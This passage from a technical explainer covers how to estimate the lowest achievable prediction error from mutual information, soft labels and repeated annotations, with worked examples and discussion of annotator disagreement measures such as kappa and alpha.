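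In the four-group example, forecasting a 57.5% chance of a positive for everyone gives an average log loss of 0.984 bits per person. Forecasting each group's true probability gives 0.574 bits, so the largest possible reduction is 0.410 bits. A model that forecast the true probabilities for the other groups but gave group C a 90% chance of being positive would have a log loss of 0.758 bits, which achieves only 55% of that reduction. Its error rate would still be 0.20, because positive and negative are equally likely in group C.

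### Forecastability

*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, March 2026) applies this result to time series, where the inputs are usually the series' own past. It defines forecastability at horizon h as the mutual information between the value h steps ahead and a declared set of information available now. Catt credits the underlying identity to DelSole's 2004 work on climate prediction. Catt's main addition is to treat forecastability as a profile across horizons.

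In a simple case, each value is a constant φ times the previous one plus Gaussian noise. Forecastability is then −½ ln(1 − φ^(2h)) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With φ = 0.3, it is 0.047 nats one step ahead and 0.004 nats two steps ahead. With φ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.16 nats at one step and 0.22 at ten. (Catt's text puts the latter above 0.5, which does not match the formula.)

Forecastability need not fall steadily as the horizon lengthens. For a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, Catt (2026) calculates in *On the Limits of Prediction* that the latest value alone gives 0.14 nats of information about the next month, 0.0004 nats about the sixth month, and about 0.5 nats about the twelfth. The paper therefore recommends listing every horizon where forecastability exceeds a chosen threshold, and calls these horizons the informative horizon set. Stopping at the first uninformative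 month would miss the seasonal peak.

These results depend heavily on the declared information. A forecaster looking six months ahead could use the value from six months ago, which is a year before the target month and provides about 0.5 nats. The gap in the middle of the profile comes from using only the latest value.

Catt also argues that when forecastability is near zero, no method can materially improve on the base rate under any loss. That depends on what counts as material. A model that predicts a 50–50 target correctly 54.5% of the time gains only about 0.004 nats, but an edge of that size could be valuable to someone making thousands of bets.

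### What the time-series data showed

*An Information-Theoretic Diagnostic Analytics Framework* (Catt, 2026), the companion study, tested the idea on the M4 collection of 100,000 business, economic and other time series. It estimated the mutual information between each value and the value h steps later, using only data from before the test period.

The estimator treats each pair as a point and finds the distance from each point to its eighth-nearest neighbour. It then counts the points that lie within that distance along each axis separately. If the two values are unrelated, many points are close on one axis but not the other, so the counts are high. If the values are strongly dependent, points that are close on one axis tend to be close on both, so the counts are low and the estimate of mutual information is high.

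Catt compared the estimates with the errors of three forecasting methods: repeating the value from the same point in the last season, exponential smoothing, and a neural network called N-BEATS. Catt measured error as a symmetric percentage error, averaged over ten starting points per series. Only 42,355 series had enough history and met the other conditions, including 983 of the 23,000 yearly ones. The table shows the neural network's results, with the series-horizon pairs in each frequency divided into thirds by estimated mutual information.

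| Frequency | Series | Rank correlation with error | Median error, lowest third | Median error, highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 393 | −0.55 | 9.76% | 0.85% |
| Daily | 3,245 | −0.10 | 2.31% | 1.29% |
| Weekly | 275 | −0.70 | 6.65% | 0.95% |
| Monthly | 29,240 | −0.47 | 9.14% | 2.08% |
| Quarterly | 8,219 | −0.62 | 13.13% | 2.68% |
| Yearly | 983 | −0.51 | 12.91% | 3.18% |

Series with higher mutual information tended to have lower errors at every frequency, but the correlation was weak for daily series, where errors were already small. Among the hourly series with the shortest histories, the correlation was close to zero (+0.01).

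A low error alone does not show that a better model is worth building, since a simple one may do just as well. But the medians suggest that the neural network improves more on a simple forecast when mutual information is high. For quarterly series in the lowest third of mutual information, the network's median error was 13.1%, against 14.0% for repeating last season's value. In the highest third, it was 2.7% against 5.2%.

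A later revision of Catt's study weakens the case for the method. It covers only the monthly series, and it drops the percentage error because degenerate forecasts can score well on that measure. It also compares mutual information with autocorrelation, which captures only linear dependence and is much simpler to compute. Mutual information ranked the series better, but its advantage in rank correlation was at most 0.028.

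*How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) uses a related quantity, the mutual information between a sequence's past and its future, to assess what a model can learn from the sequence.

### Why mutual information is hard to estimate

Catt's study used one past value at a time, which keeps the estimation problem small. Using many inputs causes the same problems as in estimating the Bayes error. Pooling distant neighbours tends to miss information, and treating every distinct input separately makes the conditional entropy look like zero. Catt considers the method most practical with at most three past values and at least 200 observations, and warns that with richer inputs it may take nearly as much work as fitting a forecasting model.

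Better estimators cannot remove the problem entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of 50 or more, the bound will with at least 96% probability be no higher than

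2 ln N + 5 nats.

With a million samples, this ceiling is about 33 nats, or 47 bits, however much information the variables really share.

The proof relies on how rarely values repeat in a sample. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. If a variable has an enormous number of rare values, a sample of N will rarely contain any of them twice. The same is true if those values are replaced with a much smaller set whose size is a modest multiple of N², just as two people in a small group rarely share a birthday. The pattern of repeats is the same in both cases, so the method cannot distinguish the two variables. But the second has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant, and a method that is valid for every distribution cannot give a lower bound above that.

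McAllester and Stratos also tested existing estimators on pairs of Gaussian variables that shared 106 nats, using 128 samples at each training step. Contrastive predictive coding, which trains a network to pick the true partner out of a batch, returned 4.85 nats, which is ln 128. Their theorem implies that guaranteeing a bound of 106 nats would take about 10²² samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) likewise describes the required sample size as exponential in the mutual information.

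Mutual information estimates without a guarantee can do better than guaranteed lower bounds. McAllester and Stratos fitted one model to predict a variable without its partner and another to predict it from its partner, then subtracted the second model's log loss from the first's. This gave 104 nats in the Gaussian test. On pairs of related news articles it gave 120 bits, while a guaranteed lower bound from the 68,348 training pairs could not exceed about 39 bits. Each loss may overestimate the entropy it approximates, so the difference may be too high or too low.

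### Why a low estimate does not show that information is absent

The logarithmic ceiling matters for targets such as sentences and images. A two-class label carries at most 0.69 nats, far below the ceiling, and it is fairly easy to show that the inputs carry some information about such a label. Label counts give H(Y), and any model's expected log loss on new cases is at least H(Y | X). The amount by which that loss falls below H(Y) is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error. The overconfident model described above would give a lower bound of 0.226 bits on the 0.410 bits of mutual information.

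A limit on accuracy instead requires a guarantee that the true mutual information is no higher than the estimate. If the estimate is 0.2 bits when the true value is 0.410 bits, the conditional entropy is calculated as 0.784 bits. Fano's inequality then gives a supposed minimum error of 0.233, which is above the true Bayes error of 0.20.

No sample can rule out such a mistake without assumptions about what patterns the data may contain. Suppose the inputs also include each person's height to the nearest nanometre, and in group C the label is positive exactly when the last digit is even. The mutual information is then at least 0.660 bits, but people of nearly equal height have unrelated labels, so a nearest-neighbour estimator would still treat group C as a coin flip. Someone who thought to check the last digit would find the pattern, though a limited model might never be able to use it. McAllester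 and Stratos compare proving that entropy is high to proving that no superintelligent model could predict the data, and conclude that the infeasibility of such proofs is unsurprising.

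## Estimating the lowest achievable error from repeated labels

The estimates described so far use one label per input, so they cannot rule out a hidden pattern, such as a label that depends on the last digit of a person's height. Collecting several labels for the same input can rule this out. In group C, repeated labels for any one person would all agree if the last digit decided the label, but would split roughly evenly if the label were a coin flip.

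Most outcomes happen only once. A child, for example, gets one grade average at 15, and nobody can rerun the school year to see whether it would be the same. Repeated labels are therefore available mainly when the target is a human judgement, such as what a photograph shows or whether a comment is offensive.

### Averaging the doubt about each item

The simplest estimator of this kind comes from Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* It needs a soft label for each item, meaning the probability that the item is positive. For n items with soft labels η₁ to ηₙ, the estimate is

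(1/n) Σ min(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ).

This follows the definition of the Bayes error for two classes, but averages over the sample instead of the population. With more classes, 1 minus the largest class probability replaces the minimum.

The formula uses neither a model nor the inputs, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without storing any patient data. The hospital also doesn't need to know which diagnosis a doctor favoured, because confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 both contribute 0.1.

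If the soft labels are the true class probabilities, the estimate is unbiased, and with probability at least 1 − δ its error is no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (8n) ).

For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the limit is 2.1 percentage points. Unlike the accuracy of nearest-neighbour estimates, this limit does not depend on the number of dimensions, so it is the same for 1,000 photographs as for 1,000 single numbers.

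Ishida and colleagues also give a version for data that contain only positive cases. If r is the class probability of a positive case and π is the share of positives in the population, the Bayes error equals

π (1 − E[ max(0, 2 − 1/r) ]),

where the average runs over positive cases only. In the four-group example π is 0.575. The bracketed maximum is 0.947 for positives from group A, 0.75 for those from B, and zero for those from C and D. Its average over all positives is 0.652, and the formula returns 0.20. Any r below one half contributes zero, so a labeller who is sure that a case falls below that line can leave out the exact number.

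All of this assumes that the true class probabilities are available, and obtaining them is the main difficulty. In their simulations, Ishida and colleagues calculated the probabilities exactly from known distributions, and the estimator was accurate even with few samples. When they used the predicted probabilities of a neural network trained on hard labels as soft labels, the estimates tended to be too low in three of the four designs, because such networks are overconfident.

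### The bias from having few labels

Soft labels usually come from asking several people for a hard label and taking the share who answer "positive". These shares are correct on average, but the error estimate computed from them is too low. If three people label a member of group C, the share who answer "positive" is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The smaller of the positive and negative shares is therefore 0 or 1/3, although its true value is one half.

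With three labels, the smaller share is 0 if they all agree and 1/3 otherwise. They fail to agree with probability 3η(1 − η), so the expected smaller share is η(1 − η). Its average over the four groups is 0.126 instead of 0.20, and adding more labels narrows this gap only slowly.

| Labels per person | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.169 |
| 50 | 0.186 |
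| 400 | 0.195 |
| Unlimited | 0.200 |

Adding more people to the sample does not change these numbers. It only makes the estimate settle more firmly on the wrong value.

By 50 labels per person, almost all the remaining bias comes from group C. In the other groups, the majority label among 50 is nearly always the more probable one, so the chance errors in the shares average out. In group C, any chance departure from an even split, in either direction, lowers the smaller share.

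Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama turn this observation into a bound in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. They prove that with m labels per item the bias is never upward, and that an item with class probability η contributes a downward bias of at most

min( η(1 − η) / (m |2η − 1|), √(π / (2m)) ).

Here π is the mathematical constant. The first term shrinks like 1/m and applies to items whose label probability is away from one half. The second shrinks like 1/√m and dominates when that probability is near one half. For the four groups and 50 labels, the bound is 0.046 and the actual bias is 0.014.

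Since nobody knows η for real items, Ushio and colleagues also derive a version that needs only an upper limit on the Bayes error, such as the error of the best available model. They apply it to CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which around 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Reduced to two classes, animals and everything else, the estimate has a bias of at most 0.00276 according to the new bound. They put the earlier bound from Ishida and colleagues at 0.557, which carries no information, since a two-class Bayes error cannot exceed 0.5. (The formula in Ishida and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of 2 and gives about 0.415, which is hardly more useful.)

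The figure of 0.00276 relies on an upper limit of 0.05%, which is the error of a Vision Transformer (an image-recognition network) on the original CIFAR-10 labels. But the 50 labels per image come from a different labelling exercise, in which people were less certain, so that limit may not apply to them. With an upper limit of 1%, the same formula gives a bias of up to 0.014.

One of two ways around the bias is to learn which label is more probable for each item. The share of labels that differ from the more probable one is then an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error, even with one label per item. Ishida and colleagues prove this, but someone who knows the more probable label for every item already has the Bayes classifier for those items.

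The other way is to estimate an interval for the lowest achievable error, which requires only two labels per item if the sample of items is large. Two independent labels for the same item disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), which is also the limiting error of the nearest-neighbour classifier. The rate at which pairs of labels disagree therefore estimates R_NN without assuming that neighbours are close. Cover and Hart's formula then gives the same interval as before, 0.148 to 0.2525 in the four-group example.

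### A model that beat the estimated minimum

Ishida and colleagues used CIFAR-10H to test whether image classifiers had reached the lowest achievable error. They divided the ten classes into two groups in four ways, such as land against water or sky, and compared the estimated Bayes error with the errors of four networks. The Vision Transformer's error was below the estimate in all four cases, which should be impossible.

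Having too few labels could not explain this, because it makes the estimate too low. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had in effect learned the test set, which contains near-copies of training images. On a version of the test set with the copies replaced, the model's error rose slightly. It rose much more on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected to resemble the originals, but even there it stayed below the estimated minimum.

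Their explanation was that the two sets of labels were made differently. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the web for terms such as "frog", shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels, and then had people remove the mislabelled ones, so a CIFAR-10 label mostly reflects the full-size picture. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken version and had to choose among ten classes. They were less certain, and their disagreement measured how hard it is to predict what another person would say about a tiny picture. The Vision Transformer was predicting what the original picture showed, which turned out to be easier.

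To make the Vision Transformer's error comparable with the estimated Bayes error, Ishida and colleagues drew one label per image at random from the CIFAR-10H answers, scored the model against those labels, and repeated this 20 times. The model's error was now equal to or slightly above the estimate. They concluded that the model had reached, or was about to reach, the lowest achievable error on CIFAR-10H.

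This second comparison was almost certain to come out this way, because on average no model can score below the estimate, even one that has memorised the test set. If 80% of an image's labellers say "animal", a model that predicts "animal" is wrong for 20% of the randomly drawn labels, and a model that predicts otherwise is wrong for 80%. The estimate assigns the image 20% in either case. The gap between the model's error and the estimate therefore shows only how often the model predicts the minority label, and how large the majority's margin is on those images.

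Ishida and colleagues built Fashion-MNIST-H by collecting several labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The task was to separate shirts, dresses, coats, pullovers and T-shirts from the other five classes. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08 points, and an ordinary ResNet-18 network had an error of 3.85% against randomly drawn labels. A better model could therefore still reduce the error on these labels by 0.37 points. A gap of this size would arise, for example, if the network predicted the wrong class on about one image in 270 where all the labels agreed, and predicted the majority label on every other image.

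### Accepting and rejecting papers

Experts sometimes supply something close to a soft label. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers score each paper and state how confident they are. Ishida and colleagues averaged the scores, giving more weight to confident reviewers. They converted the average into a probability of acceptance with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve, and then applied their estimator to each year's data.

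| Year | Estimated Bayes error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.8% | ±1.0 |
| 2018 | 8.7% | ±0.9 |
| 2019 | 7.9% | ±0.7 |
| 2020 | 8.8% | ±0.5 |
| 2021 | 9.3% | ±0.5 |
| 2022 | 9.6% | ±0.5 |
| 2023 | 8.0% | ±0.4 |

The calculation assumes that the decision on each paper is effectively a coin toss weighted by the reviewers' average score. Under that assumption, 8.0% is the lowest error achievable from the average score alone. Someone who could also read the reviews and the authors' replies might do better.

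The estimates therefore do not limit how well a model could predict the decision from the paper itself. Such a model would have the text but not the reviewers' scores, so it would have to guess what the reviewers thought. Its lowest achievable error could be well above 10%, because much of the scores' predictive power comes from the opinions of three or four particular people.

Ushio and colleagues repeated the exercise with 32,829 papers from 2017 to 2025. They describe the result as the chance that "the ideal, most competent possible reviewer" rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. The data do not support that reading, because the labels record the conference's decisions and not the quality of the papers.

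### Why calibrated soft labels are not enough

People's stated confidence is often too high or too low, and so is a language model's when it serves as the labeller. Calibration corrects this by adjusting the soft labels until, for example, 70% of the items with a soft label of 0.7 are positive. Ushio and colleagues show that the estimate can be badly wrong even when the soft labels are perfectly calibrated. In their example, the two classes are equally common and the inputs separate them completely, so the Bayes error is zero. If a labeller answers 0.5 for every item, the labels are perfectly calibrated but the estimated error is 0.5.

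In the four-group example, giving everyone the base rate of 0.575 is also perfectly calibrated, and it yields an estimate of 0.425. Calibrated soft labels give the lowest error for predicting the target from the soft label alone, and a soft label, like any processing of the inputs, may merge people whom the inputs distinguish. If the soft labels contain no information beyond the inputs, an estimate from calibrated soft labels can be too high but not too low, apart from sampling error.

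Raw shares from a few labellers have the opposite fault of making the estimate too low, and they are not calibrated. Suppose each person in the four groups has three labels, plus a fourth that is held out. Among people whose first three labels are all positive, the raw share is 100%, but only 86% of the fourth labels are positive. For people with two, one and no positive labels, the figures are 69%, 45% and 11%. Using these frequencies as soft labels raises the estimate from 0.126 to 0.219. This is slightly above the true 0.20 because three labels do not fully reveal which group a person belongs to.

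Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which uses the soft labels only to rank the items. Besides the possibly distorted soft label, each item needs one hard label drawn from the true distribution. The method sorts the items by soft label and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the hard labels in squared error. If five sorted items have the hard labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are out of order, so the method averages them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The estimator then uses these values in place of the soft labels.

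Suppose underconfident labellers report 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20 for groups A to D. The raw estimate is 0.30. The ranking is still correct, so with enough hard labels isotonic calibration recovers the true probabilities, and the estimate falls to 0.20. Ushio and colleagues prove that whenever the distortion preserves the ranking, the estimate converges to the Bayes error at least as fast as n^(−1/3). At that rate, halving the estimation error could take eight times as many items, compared with four times as many when the soft labels are exact. If each soft label is the average of a few noisy answers, this adds a further error that more items may not remove, but more labels per item would reduce it.

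Some ranking mistakes don't change the estimate. If labellers placed group C above group B, isotonic calibration would merge the two at 0.65, but the estimate would still be 0.20 because "positive" is the best guess for both. If they instead placed B at the bottom, below D, calibration would merge B and D at 0.425, and the estimate would rise to 0.35. When Ushio and colleagues scrambled the order at random in simulations, the estimates stayed almost indistinguishable from the true values as long as fewer than 2.5% of pairs were out of order.

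On CIFAR-10H, calibrating against the original labels removed most of the overestimate. To compare calibration methods where the true Bayes error is unknown, Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee, the test that adds known amounts of label noise. They ran it on six datasets, including three with 100 labels per item, in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from or explains another. On every dataset, isotonic calibration fell outside the permitted range by an average of at most 0.31 percentage points, and Platt scaling did equally well. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling, missed by 8.8 points on Fashion-MNIST. The results of another common method, which sorts the soft labels into bins, depended heavily on the number of bins.

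### Three labels per comment

Datasets with 50 or 100 labels per item are rare. GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", averages 3.4 labels per comment. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, August 2026) estimates how much of a classifier's error on this dataset is unavoidable, and the estimate depends mainly on the statistical method.

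The target was the label of a randomly chosen annotator, with the emotions grouped into seven categories. A widely used public classifier had an error of 0.388. Inoshita estimated the lowest achievable error with several methods designed to estimate entropy. The plug-in method, which treats the observed label shares as the true probabilities, gave 0.258. This suggests that a better model could remove a third of the errors. The Bayesian Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek (NSB) method, which allows for labels that a small sample misses, gave 0.391. This suggests that the classifier had no room to improve.

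Entropy estimated from a few labels is too low for the same reason that the estimated minimum error is. In the four-group example, the plug-in estimate of conditional entropy with three labels per person is 0.348 bits instead of 0.574. Inoshita estimates the shortfall at about one bit with three labels and five or more plausible emotions. NSB and similar corrections compensate by making assumptions about unseen labels, and three labels per comment provide little evidence for checking those assumptions.

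Inoshita then made the test stricter in two ways. The study split each comment's annotators into two groups, one to set the minimum error and one to score the classifier, because using the same annotators for both could let the same labeling noise affect both results. It also fitted a model in which every annotator sometimes answers carelessly, and removed the estimated effect of this noise. The unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and on whether the noise was removed. A share above 1 would mean that the classifier's error was below the minimum, and Inoshita treats it as a sign that the estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training.

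The only claim that passed every check was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. The true share is probably much higher. The plug-in method used to calculate this figure underestimates unavoidable error, and the calculation left out careless answers. No model could have predicted those answers, but they still count against the classifier when Inoshita scores it.

The unavoidable share also depended on the classifier. With the estimator held fixed, it was close to 1 for three of the fine-tuned models, 0.92 for a fourth, and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024 that was given eight examples. Inoshita notes that a larger fine-tuned network did no better than the smaller ones, but this is weak evidence of a limit because the study included no strong language model.

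An estimate based on three labels can be misleading. In the four-group example, a model with an error of 0.21 is nearly as good as possible. Someone who compared that error with the three-label estimate of 0.126 would conclude that 40% of the model's errors were avoidable, and might put a lot of work into trying to avoid them.

### Rare classes: balanced error and AUC

Inoshita also calculated a minimum error for each emotion separately, treating each as a yes-or-no question. It was 0.218 for "neutral" and 0.0033 for "grief". Annotators applied the grief label only about 0.3% of the time, so a classifier that never predicted grief would have an error close to the minimum. The low minimum therefore doesn't show that grief is easy to recognise.

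Balanced error avoids this problem by averaging the error rate among positives with the error rate among negatives. Never predicting grief gives a balanced error of 50%. In September 2026, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, in which "BER" stands for balanced error rate, extended the soft-label method to this measure and to AUC. If θ is the share of positives in the population, the lowest possible balanced error is

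½ E[ min( η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ) ) ].

The best rule is now to answer "positive" when η is at least θ, instead of at least one half. In the four-group example, θ is 0.575, so the best guess for group C, where both answers used to be equally good, becomes "negative". This rule misses 23.9% of the positives and wrongly flags 14.7% of the negatives, for a balanced error of 0.193.

For AUC, the best ranking orders people by η. If η and η′ are the class probabilities of two people drawn at random, the highest possible AUC is

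1 − E[ min( η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η) ) ] / (2θ(1 − θ)).

This is 0.884 for the four groups. The remaining 0.116 comes from pairs in which the positive person's group has a lower η than the negative person's, and from pairs within the same group, which count half.

Rare classes make these limits harder to estimate. With exact soft labels, a known proportion of positives θ and 10,000 items, the 95% guarantee for the AUC is ±0.04 if the classes are equally common and ±0.19 if 1% of the items are positive. Isotonic calibration also works here when the soft labels are distorted, but the bound on its error in estimating the balanced error grows in proportion to 1/θ. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 20% of them positive, the calibrated estimates were close to the true values, which lay far outside the confidence intervals of the estimates from the distorted labels.

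The paper also adapts FeeBee to the two measures. If the tester replaces a fraction ν of the labels with random labels that are positive with probability θ, a minimum balanced error of b becomes (1 − ν)b + ν/2. In the four-group example, replacing 40% of the labels raises the minimum from 0.193 to 0.316, and an estimator's output should rise accordingly. The test can detect a constant bias in an estimator, which measuring its variability by resampling the data would miss.

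All these corrections for distorted labels assume that the distortion is roughly the same function of η for every item. If labellers misjudge one kind of item, such as sarcastic comments, their labels can put whole groups of items in the wrong order, and the corrections cannot then recover the true probabilities without further information about the items.

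## What disagreement between annotators does and does not show

The estimators in the previous section treat each annotator's label as a random draw, so disagreement on an item measures how unpredictable its label is. But annotators can also disagree because one pressed the wrong key, because the instructions did not cover the case, or because they differ on what counts as offensive. These causes can produce labels that look the same, but they put different limits on what a model could achieve.

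### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high by chance. Two people who answer "negative" 95% of the time without reading anything would agree on 90.5% of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the raw agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, keeping their own label frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

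Suppose two annotators label 8,000 people from the four-group example, each answering "positive" with probability η. On average, both answer "positive" for 3,590 people and "negative" for 2,390, so they agree on 74.75%. Each answers "positive" 57.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.575² + 0.425² = 0.511, and kappa is (0.7475 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.48. This is also the highest possible R-squared for the example, because with two classes and interchangeable annotators both formulas give the share of the labels' variance that the inputs account for.

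Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. It calculates D_e from the annotators' pooled label frequencies, whereas kappa keeps them separate. In the example the frequencies are equal, so alpha is also 0.48. If one annotator marked 60% of a large set of items positive, the other marked 40%, and they agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.62 and alpha 0.60.

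### Why neither coefficient gives a Bayes error

Both coefficients divide by the chance disagreement, which depends on how common each label is. If η were the same for everyone, kappa would be zero whether η was 0.02 or 0.50, but the Bayes error would be 0.02 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. If only 1% of labels were positive, a kappa of 0.48 would put the Bayes error between 0.5% and 1%, compared with 20% in the four-group example.

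In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave each question in the Danish part of a benchmark one of two labels. All three agreed on 84% of the questions, and pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.25. These figures imply that the rarer label made up about 8% of all labels, so always guessing the common one would match a randomly chosen annotator about 92% of the time. The low kappa means that the annotators rarely agreed on which questions deserved the rare label, but we can infer little from it about the error rate. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to rare labels, was 0.88 on the same data.

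Raw agreement is more useful here. If annotators label independently, their rate of disagreement gives an interval for the Bayes error, as the previous section showed. The Bayes error is never higher than that rate, so a predictor that sees what the annotators see can match one of them at least as often as they match each other. In the four-group example, two annotators agree 74.75% of the time, but the best predictor matches a random annotator 80% of the time. This contradicts the common belief, which *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) adopted as its main hypothesis, that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit on a classifier's performance. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) found in simulations that models could beat the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators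 were noisy and used different criteria.

### Where disagreement comes from

Some disagreement comes from slips of attention, and some comes from ambiguity in the item. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open, at least grammatically, whether the bird or the cage can talk. Other disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a comment that condemned men for using insulting words about their girlfriends. Three annotators rated it inoffensive and two rated it offensive, perhaps because it repeated the insults.

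Instructions can matter more than any of these. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
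| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The posts were identical, so most of the disagreement in the first two groups cannot have come from information missing from the posts. But the guidelines also changed the target. People who apply a rule consistently may still disagree about what they personally find hateful.

Labels in group C of the four-group example split evenly, and whether a model could predict them depends on the cause of the split. If every annotator decides at random, nothing can predict the labels. If half the annotators always answer "positive" for people in this group and the other half always answer "negative", a model given the annotator's identity can predict every label in the group. The Bayes error then falls from 0.20 to 0.075, as it did when a new input resolved group C. An extra rule in the instructions could have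 the same effect.

### Asking the same person again

Repeating the task with the same annotators can separate some of these causes. For a given item, let p be an annotator's own probability of answering "positive". If annotators have forgotten their earlier answers, then

disagreement between annotators = average disagreement with oneself + 2 Var(p),

where the variance is taken across annotators. In group C the left side is 0.5. Annotators who decide at random contradict themselves half the time, so the variance is zero. Annotators with fixed opposing views never contradict themselves, so the variance accounts for everything.

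Annotators disagree both with each other and with their own earlier answers. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rescored some of the images five months later. Their two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.788, higher than the correlation between different people but well short of 1. Researchers rarely report such checks, according to *Consistency is Key* (2023). In that paper's experiments, as summarised by Xu and Jurgens (2026) in *Beyond Consensus*, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

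A careful annotator can still be inconsistent by alternating between two reasonable readings. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. The segment boundaries were fairly stable (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were much less so (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the expert often assigned much the same sequence of roles but started it one step earlier or later. The study had only one annotator, but that person had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the changes.

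### Asking for reasons and judging them later

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from valid differences directly. The task was natural language inference, which asks whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 label-reason pairs, including their own, without being told who wrote them.

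In one example, the premise was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the premise gives no maximum price, and all four annotators accepted this reason. A third chose "contradiction" because the price in the text is 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but later rejected that reason. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it, so "contradiction" was an error here, although a majority vote of the other annotators would have kept it.

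Annotators stood by 89% of their own pairs. Discarding the rest raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only pairs that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some increase was to be expected, because the filters remove labels that people reject. The disagreement that remained is more informative. Items averaged 1.76 different labels before filtering, 1.50 after the first filter and 1.28 after the second. The researchers deliberately drew the items from a collection with mixed labels, so these figures do not describe inference items in general.

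### Models with item and annotator effects

Statistical models are meant to separate the causes of disagreement without using annotators' reasons. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 model assumes that every item has a single hidden true label and every annotator has fixed error rates. It alternates between estimating the labels from the error rates and the error rates from the labels. Xu and Jurgens point out that such a model attributes disagreement to unreliable annotators instead of ambiguous items. It would assign everyone in group C a true label even if there were nothing to discover beyond the annotators' even split.

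*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a framework that also lets the true label differ between annotators. It separates item difficulty, the annotator's general tendencies, temporary influences such as fatigue, and the annotator's own interpretation of the item. The paper applied the framework to the VariErr data with three regressions. The table gives the standard deviation of each effect on the log-odds scale.

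| Outcome | Items | Annotators | Other effects | Odds ratio for ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.22 (trial) | 9.05 |
| Annotator later rejects own label | 0.05 | 1.19 | | 0.68 |
| Judge accepts a label | 0.97 | 1.08 (judge), 0.13 (labeller) | 0.48 (pair) | |

When labels are judged against the consensus, an item one standard deviation harder than average has about twice the odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average has 1.35 times the odds. When labels are judged against the annotators' own later views, errors depend heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. The pair effect in the third regression means that some annotators tended to accept particular colleagues' labels more than their general leniency would explain. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual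 truths better than a single shared one.

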